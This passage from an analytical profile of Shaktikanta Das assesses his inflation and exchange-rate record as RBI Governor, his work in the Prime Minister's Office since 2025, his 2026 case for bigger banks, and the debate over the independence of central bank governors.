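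Das defended the RBI's priorities. "Tolerance of high inflation was a necessity, and we stand by our decision," he said in June, according to Udayavani's *RBI not behind the curve; tolerance of high inflation was a necessity* (2022). He argued that turning to inflation earlier would have been disastrous for the economy. Ashima Goyal, another committee member, also thought it unwise to overreact to price shocks while the recovery was shaky, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Not 'Behind The Curve' In Hiking Repo Rate*.

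He also gave a technical defence in an interview published by the RBI, saying that the RBI had to drain the surplus cash first because otherwise overnight rates would not respond to a higher repo rate. The RBI had ended its bond-buying programme in October 2021. In April 2022 it opened a new deposit facility that paid banks 40 basis points more than the reverse repo rate, so overnight rates began to rise a month before the repo rate did.

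Das has the stronger case on the missed target. Varma later told Saha, of Business Standard, that rate changes take three to five quarters to work. By that estimate, the RBI would have had to act by about mid-2021 to affect inflation in the first quarter of 2022. Even if it had brought inflation below 6 per cent that quarter, it would probably have missed the target one quarter later, because inflation stayed above the limit for five quarters in all, according to the RBI's *Review of Monetary Policy Framework* (2025).

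The critics are more convincing about the RBI's promises on future policy. By early 2022 inflation was already slightly above 6 per cent, and the RBI was still committed to a policy designed for the pandemic. Das became more cautious about making such commitments. Outlook Business' *Governor Shaktikanta Das Against Pause In Rate Hikes* quotes his view in December 2022 that explicit guidance on future rates would be counterproductive while rates were rising amid so much uncertainty.

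### The long hold

The committee raised the repo rate at each of the five policy meetings after May, and it reached 6.5 per cent in February 2023. The increases came to 250 basis points in nine months. The rate then stayed there for the rest of Das's term.

Food prices were the main difficulty. Inflation fell to 4.8 per cent in June 2023, then jumped to 7.4 per cent in July because vegetable prices rose. Higher interest rates do not increase the supply of vegetables, and Das preferred to wait for such shocks to pass. But he worried that if they kept coming, people would start to expect high inflation and build it into wages and prices, so he did not want to cut rates either.

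By December 2023 Varma, who had wanted higher rates sooner, was worried that they would stay high for too long. He was concerned about the real interest rate, roughly the interest rate minus expected inflation. If the repo rate stays at 6.5 per cent while expected inflation falls from 5 to 4 per cent, the real rate rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. Varma therefore wanted the committee to base its decisions on projected inflation rather than past figures.

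In 2024 the government's annual Economic Survey suggested that the RBI should target core inflation, which leaves out food and fuel, since interest rates have little effect on the supply of food. Das disagreed. Food and fuel made up more than half of the consumption basket, and he argued that persistent increases in food prices could spread to other prices through wages. He rejected the idea again in Washington that October. International practice supports his position, since by the RBI's count Uganda is the only country that targets core inflation.

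### Reserves and the rupee

India held $487 billion of foreign exchange reserves in May 2020, equivalent to a year's imports. Reserves later passed $700 billion. Business Today gives roughly $700 billion for the end of Das's term, but that is closer to the peak. *The charts Indian policymakers should worry about* (Anand, Felman and Subramanian, 2024) calculated in late December that the RBI had lost more than $50 billion of reserves since the end of September.

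The RBI builds up reserves by buying dollars with rupees when foreign money flows into India, which also restrains the rupee's rise. When money leaves, it can sell the dollars to slow the rupee's fall. Das believed large reserves prevented panic even when the RBI did not use them. After the invasion of Ukraine, he said, "the market knew the RBI was sitting on a pile of reserves". He also had the RBI buy gold as a long-term hedge and bring home some of the gold it kept abroad. But holding reserves is costly because safe foreign assets usually earn less than the same money would in India.

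The rupee fell by 8 per cent between April and October 2022. Das pointed out that most major currencies had lost more against the dollar. From December 2022 the rupee hardly moved, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) changed its description of India's exchange rate policy in practice from "floating" to "stabilised arrangement" for the period up to October 2023. According to a summary by NIPFP (2023), a public finance institute in Delhi, the IMF reasoned that the rupee had traded in such a narrow range that the RBI had probably intervened more than was needed to calm disorderly markets.

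The RBI and the government objected to the IMF's reclassification, saying the rupee was stable because India's external finances had improved and that the RBI intervened only to curb volatility that economic conditions did not justify, according to Deccan Herald's *IMF's India exchange rate regime reclassification faces RBI pushback*. Many of the IMF's directors noted the disagreement. The IMF bases the label on a statistical test, as Outlook Business' *Interventions In Forex Market To Curb Volatility* noted, so the label alone cannot show what the RBI intended. But stronger finances do not easily explain why a floating currency would barely move for eleven months.

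Felman and Subramanian (2024), in *Has the exchange rate regime changed for the worse?*, made a broader criticism while Das was still in office. Arvind Subramanian had been the government's chief economic adviser. With Abhishek Anand, the two economists later argued that in 2022 the RBI had dropped three decades of flexibility and in effect pegged the rupee to the dollar. Anand, Felman and Subramanian, in *Why did RBI replace flexible exchange rate with de facto peg*, listed three costs:

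- An overvalued rupee made Indian exports less competitive.
- Defending it drained cash from the banks when growth was slowing, since the RBI takes rupees out of circulation when it sells dollars.
- Traders who expected the defence to fail had a reason to bet against the rupee, which would force the RBI to spend still more reserves.

They estimated that the RBI had used up about $200 billion over three episodes. Subramanian called Das's successor a "victim" of the policy, according to Business Today's *'New RBI guv has been dealt an impossible hand...'* (2025).

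There is a reasonable case for a steady rupee. In *Why India Should Stop Treating Currency Depreciation as a Growth Strategy*, Gurumurthy (2025) answered these critics by arguing that a weaker rupee now raises inflation and the cost of capital without guaranteeing more competitive exports. R. Gurumurthy is a former central banker who managed the rupee and the reserves, not the journalist who joined the RBI's board in 2018. His argument supports managing the rupee, but the RBI said it was only curbing volatility. Former Governor Subbarao said in BasisPoint Insight's *Subbarao Flags RBI’s Excessive FX Intervention, Seeks Policy Clarity* that a central bank should smooth the currency's path but not "engineer the trajectory".

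The rupee's later fall supports the critics to some extent. It slid from 84 to 87 per dollar between November 2024 and February 2025. The dollar was rising against most currencies at the time, but Ideas for India noted that the rupee's fall was larger than any the RBI had allowed in the previous two years.

### The end of his term

Das explained his decisions in long televised addresses called Governor's Statements, often quoting Gandhi. His successor kept the practice but shortened the speeches, according to Business Standard's *From crises to inflation* (2026). Das was well regarded abroad. The journal Central Banking named him Governor of the Year for 2023, and the magazine Global Finance graded him A+ in 2023 and 2024.

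Growth slowed in late 2024, and ministers publicly called for lower interest rates. On 6 December, Das announced in his last policy decision that the monetary policy committee had kept the repo rate at 6.5 per cent. Das did not decide alone, but this is the clearest public case of him refusing something the government wanted. His term ended on 10 December, and the government replaced him with Sanjay Malhotra, who had also been Revenue Secretary.

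## What has Das done in the Prime Minister's Office since 2025?

Das was out of office for about ten weeks. On 22 February 2025 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet (2025), which approves senior government appointments, made him Principal Secretary-2 to the Prime Minister, a title nobody had held before. Unlike at the RBI, he has no fixed term, and his appointment ends when Modi's term does or earlier if the government orders it. He had started by 7 March, when he called on President Droupadi Murmu in his new capacity, according to a photograph caption from Rashtrapati Bhavan (2025), the president's office.

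### Two principal secretaries

The Principal Secretary is normally the most senior civil servant in the Prime Minister's Office (PMO). The Statesman's *New Framework* describes the job as advising the Prime Minister, making sure policies are carried out and coordinating between ministries. Open's *Minds Behind the Momentum* says that P. K. Mishra, who holds the first post, checks the details of proposals before they reach Modi and vets key appointments. A principal secretary has no ministry of his own, and his power comes from access to the Prime Minister. Ministers who want the Prime Minister's approval usually have to satisfy the PMO's staff first.

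Mishra worked for Modi in Gujarat and has been Principal Secretary since September 2019. He still held the post on 23 September 2026, when he opened a State Bank of India conference, according to Hindustan Times' *PM's principal secretary PK Mishra inaugurates SBI conclave, outlines India's growth path* (2026). Rediff reported that two people had never before served as principal secretary at the same time, though officials had shared the office's work earlier. Mishra split tasks with his predecessor during Modi's first term, and The Hindu's *P.K. Mishra emerges PMO power centre* described a written order that divided the work among Mishra, the national security adviser and a principal adviser. Mishra's part included appointments, personnel, law and the Cabinet agenda.

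Accounts conflict on how Mishra and Das divide the work. Mahapatra, writing the day after the appointment, expected Das to be the PMO's link to the finance ministry and the RBI, and to help with government investment, the trade wars started by Donald Trump and the unsteady rupee. But four months later Cherian, in *P.K. Mishra and Shaktikanta Das Are South Block’s New Power Couple*, wrote that Mishra oversaw the economic ministries, infrastructure and appointments, while Das oversaw ministries such as health, agriculture and education. Cherian's account probably deserves more weight than Mahapatra's forecast because he was describing an arrangement already in place, though he cites no order or official.

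In practice the boundary seems loose. On 7 July 2026 Mishra chaired a review of how El Niño might affect the monsoon crops, according to the Prime Minister's official website, PMIndia (2026). The review concerned agriculture but also disaster planning, a long-standing interest of his. That autumn, he and Das gave speeches on financial markets within five weeks of each other.

Mahapatra quoted a retired senior official who thought Das could take over from Mishra in "six months to one year", but Das had not done so nineteen months later.

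### What he has worked on

Das has worked mostly out of public view in the PMO, after years of explaining policy publicly as Economic Affairs Secretary and then as Governor. IANS's *PM Modi meets top Secretaries to discuss next-generation reforms* (2026) lists him and Mishra among those at a meeting on 30 June 2026 between Modi and the secretaries of all central ministries, and Deccan Chronicle's *PM Modi Meets Top Bureaucrats To Boost Governance, Viksit Bharat* also lists him as present. The meeting covered deregulation and making India more self-reliant. The government had recently launched a programme called "52 Reforms in 52 Weeks".

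Modi then met the secretaries in smaller groups. PMIndia's *PM Chairs Third High-Level Meeting with Secretaries to Government of India* mentions only "senior officials from the Prime Minister’s Office", without naming them, and PMIndia's release on an earlier meeting in the series uses the same words. Das may well have attended both meetings. But these documents do not connect him with any particular tax change, trade agreement or committee, and his presence on 30 June does not show that he designed any of the deregulation discussed that day. Advisers in a prime minister's office seldom get public credit, so a short official record is weak evidence that he has done little.

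Unnamed officials have made larger claims for the arrangement. Choudhury (2025), in *The double engine in Prime Minister Narendra Modi's office*, quoted one who said that a decision that used to take the PMO "say" 15 days now took seven. A second senior person could plausibly have that effect if files had been piling up on Mishra's desk. But the word "say" suggests that the figures were illustrative rather than measured, and the official listed no decisions that anyone could check.

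Speed also has drawbacks. Cherian worries that ministers will wait for signals from the PMO instead of setting a direction themselves, and that two unelected officials now hold so much power that their office has become a "single point of failure". He considers both men immensely capable, but objects to the structure regardless of who holds the two posts.

### The case for bigger banks

In a keynote speech in Mumbai on 27 October 2026, Das said that mergers of state-owned banks over the past decade had laid a foundation, according to Business Standard's *Shaktikanta Das pitches for bigger banks, deeper corporate bond market* (2026). He said India now needed banks with the size, resilience and international presence to compete with the world's leading lenders. The newspaper took this as a signal that more mergers were needed.

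The ambition is Modi's, who said in his Independence Day speech that August that India should have a bank among the world's top five. *Building banks for a global India* (Sinha and Rajpurohit, 2026) supports the goal, but notes that mergers had cut the number of state-owned banks from 27 in 2017 to 12 and that State Bank of India still ranked only 45th in the world by assets.

Das argued for larger institutions on the grounds that they are better placed to "underwrite complex projects" and can absorb shocks in a volatile world. The first reason is fairly convincing. Regulators limit a bank's lending to any one borrower to a share of the bank's capital, so a bank with twice the capital can make a loan twice as large. Several smaller banks can share a loan to build a port or a power station, but they must agree on terms and, if the borrower stops paying, on what to do next.

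The argument about shocks needs more support. Suppose two banks each have assets of 10 trillion rupees and capital of 1 trillion. If they merge, the new bank has assets of 20 trillion and capital of 2 trillion, and a loss of 10 per cent of its assets would still wipe out its capital. The merger makes them safer only if their losses would have come at different times, or if the new bank is better run. India's state-owned banks had lent heavily in the same credit boom, and their loans went bad at the same time.

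The failure of a large bank is also more expensive. When a small bank fails, the authorities can look for a buyer, as the RBI did for Lakshmi Vilas Bank. If a very large bank collapsed, payments and credit could stop across the country, so the government would have to rescue it at almost any price. Lenders know this and charge the bank less, which gives its managers more room to take risks. State Bank of India led the rescue of Yes Bank in 2020, but no Indian bank is big enough to do the same for State Bank of India, or for a rival built to the same size, so taxpayers would have to pay. They recently paid for the clean-up of the banks' bad loans. Business Standard's *Banking for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a column published three weeks before the speech, called that clean-up "very costly" and complained that it had come with no accountability.

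Das has acted on this danger before, in his 2021 rules for non-bank lenders, which were stricter for larger firms. Wanting bigger banks now is consistent with those rules if he also wants the banks to hold more capital and accept closer supervision, though both would offset some of the savings that size is supposed to bring. How a bank grows also matters, because new capital from investors adds to its cushion against losses, while a merger alone does not.

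His other four priorities were a deeper corporate bond market, stronger municipal bonds (which let cities borrow from investors), wider insurance coverage and wider pension coverage. Free Press Journal's *Shaktikanta Das Calls For Globally Competitive Indian Banks, Stronger Credit Markets* (2026) reported that he also discussed green investment and noted that banks had become more profitable and better capitalised.

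These four share a rationale. Banks rely on deposits that customers can often withdraw at short notice, while a motorway or a water system may take decades to pay for itself. Insurers and pension funds collect money that they will not need for many years, so long-term bonds suit them. This less glamorous part of the speech is the safer plan to the extent that it would help companies and cities borrow more from these investors, because banks would then carry less of the risk of building infrastructure and India would have less need of giant banks.

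Within a week of the speech, the government appointed the committee on banking reform that Sitharaman had promised in that year's budget. Rao (2026), in *India's Banking Reforms Must Look Beyond Bigger Banks*, lists its members: the chairman, Suresh N. Patel, who used to head the national anti-corruption commission; a serving and a former deputy governor of the RBI; and a former head of the state-owned Indian Bank. Das is not a member, so the resemblance between the committee's proposals and his speech is not enough reason to credit him with them. Rao, a former banker, wants the committee to give competition and risk management as much attention as the size of banks.

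Gurumurthy (2026), the former central banker who had defended a steady rupee, made a different complaint in *Banking Reform*. The committee's terms do not specify whether it should study banks as part of the wider financial system, in which non-bank lenders, mutual funds, insurers and pension funds all depend on one another for money. Das faced this problem in his first months as Governor, after IL&FS defaulted. Larger bond markets would create more of these connections, so his own programme makes Gurumurthy's question more pressing.

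### Talk of the finance ministry

In June 2026 newspapers speculated that Das would become finance minister. The Week's *Will former RBI governor Shaktikanta Das replace Nirmala Sitharaman as finance minister?* (2026) reported talk of a Cabinet reshuffle in which Sitharaman would move to the human resource development ministry. The government had renamed that ministry the Ministry of Education in 2020, which makes the rumour less credible. Kerala Kaumudi's *Major cabinet reset expected post-PM’s Seychelles visit* (2026) predicted the changes immediately after Modi's return on 29 June.

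The next day Das attended the meeting of secretaries as a principal secretary. He was still Principal Secretary-2 when he spoke in Mumbai on 27 October, and Sitharaman was still finance minister. Promotion to minister would also have changed the nature of his career, because he would have needed a seat in Parliament within six months.

### From the central bank to the government

A central bank sometimes has to refuse what the government wants, most often lower interest rates or more money. Critics of the appointment asked whether a Governor who might later get a government job can properly refuse such requests.

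In *Why Former RBI Governor Shaktikanta Das’s Appointment in PMO is Unusual*, Mahaprashasta compares Das with Manmohan Singh, who led the RBI in the 1980s and became finance minister in 1991. Singh made his political allegiance public by joining the Congress party, whereas Das came in as an official and remained formally neutral while working at the centre of a political government. Mahaprashasta groups Das with other career officials whose senior posts might look like rewards for carrying out the BJP's decisions.

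The article is wrong that Das replaced Mishra. It also overstates its case by claiming that no former Governor had ever joined the topmost layer of the executive. Singh went straight from the RBI to the Planning Commission in 1985 as its deputy chairman, and C. Rangarajan later chaired the economic advisory council that served Singh as Prime Minister. Das is, however, the first former Governor to help run the Prime Minister's own office.

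Mahaprashasta also argued that the appointment undid the reputation for independence that Das had won in his last months at the RBI, when he resisted pressure from ministers to cut rates. That does not follow, because Das kept rates unchanged in December and was back in government by February, evidently without losing Modi's trust. The worry about later Governors is stronger, because one who hopes for a similar post has a reason not to annoy the Prime Minister, and outsiders cannot tell whether that hope influenced a particular decision. A compulsory gap between the two jobs would help, but it would keep some useful people out of government for a while.

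The Statesman supported the appointment, arguing that the PMO needed technical knowledge of finance, that Das could improve coordination between the government and financial institutions, and that policy might become less purely political as a result. The argument has some merit, since prime ministers hear from many people who want cheaper credit, and Das can explain from experience why a central bank might refuse it.

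Mahapatra, who also welcomed the appointment, expected Das to keep "a close tab" on decisions at the finance ministry and the RBI, which critics would find less reassuring. By law the Monetary Policy Committee sets the repo rate, and Sanjay Malhotra, the Governor, does not report to Das. If Cherian is right about the division of work, Das does not handle appointments either, which limits his influence over who runs the RBI. But if Das, his predecessor, called on the Prime Minister's behalf, Malhotra could hardly treat it as ordinary advice.

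Mahapatra thought Modi would rely on Das's expertise when the rupee was volatile, but he also noted that critics blamed Das for not letting the currency adjust while he was Governor. Das would therefore be advising on the results of his own policy. A principal secretary's advice to the Prime Minister on the currency is not published, unlike the votes of the RBI's committee members on interest rates. Das has long preferred to settle differences between the government and the RBI in private, and his present job makes that easier.
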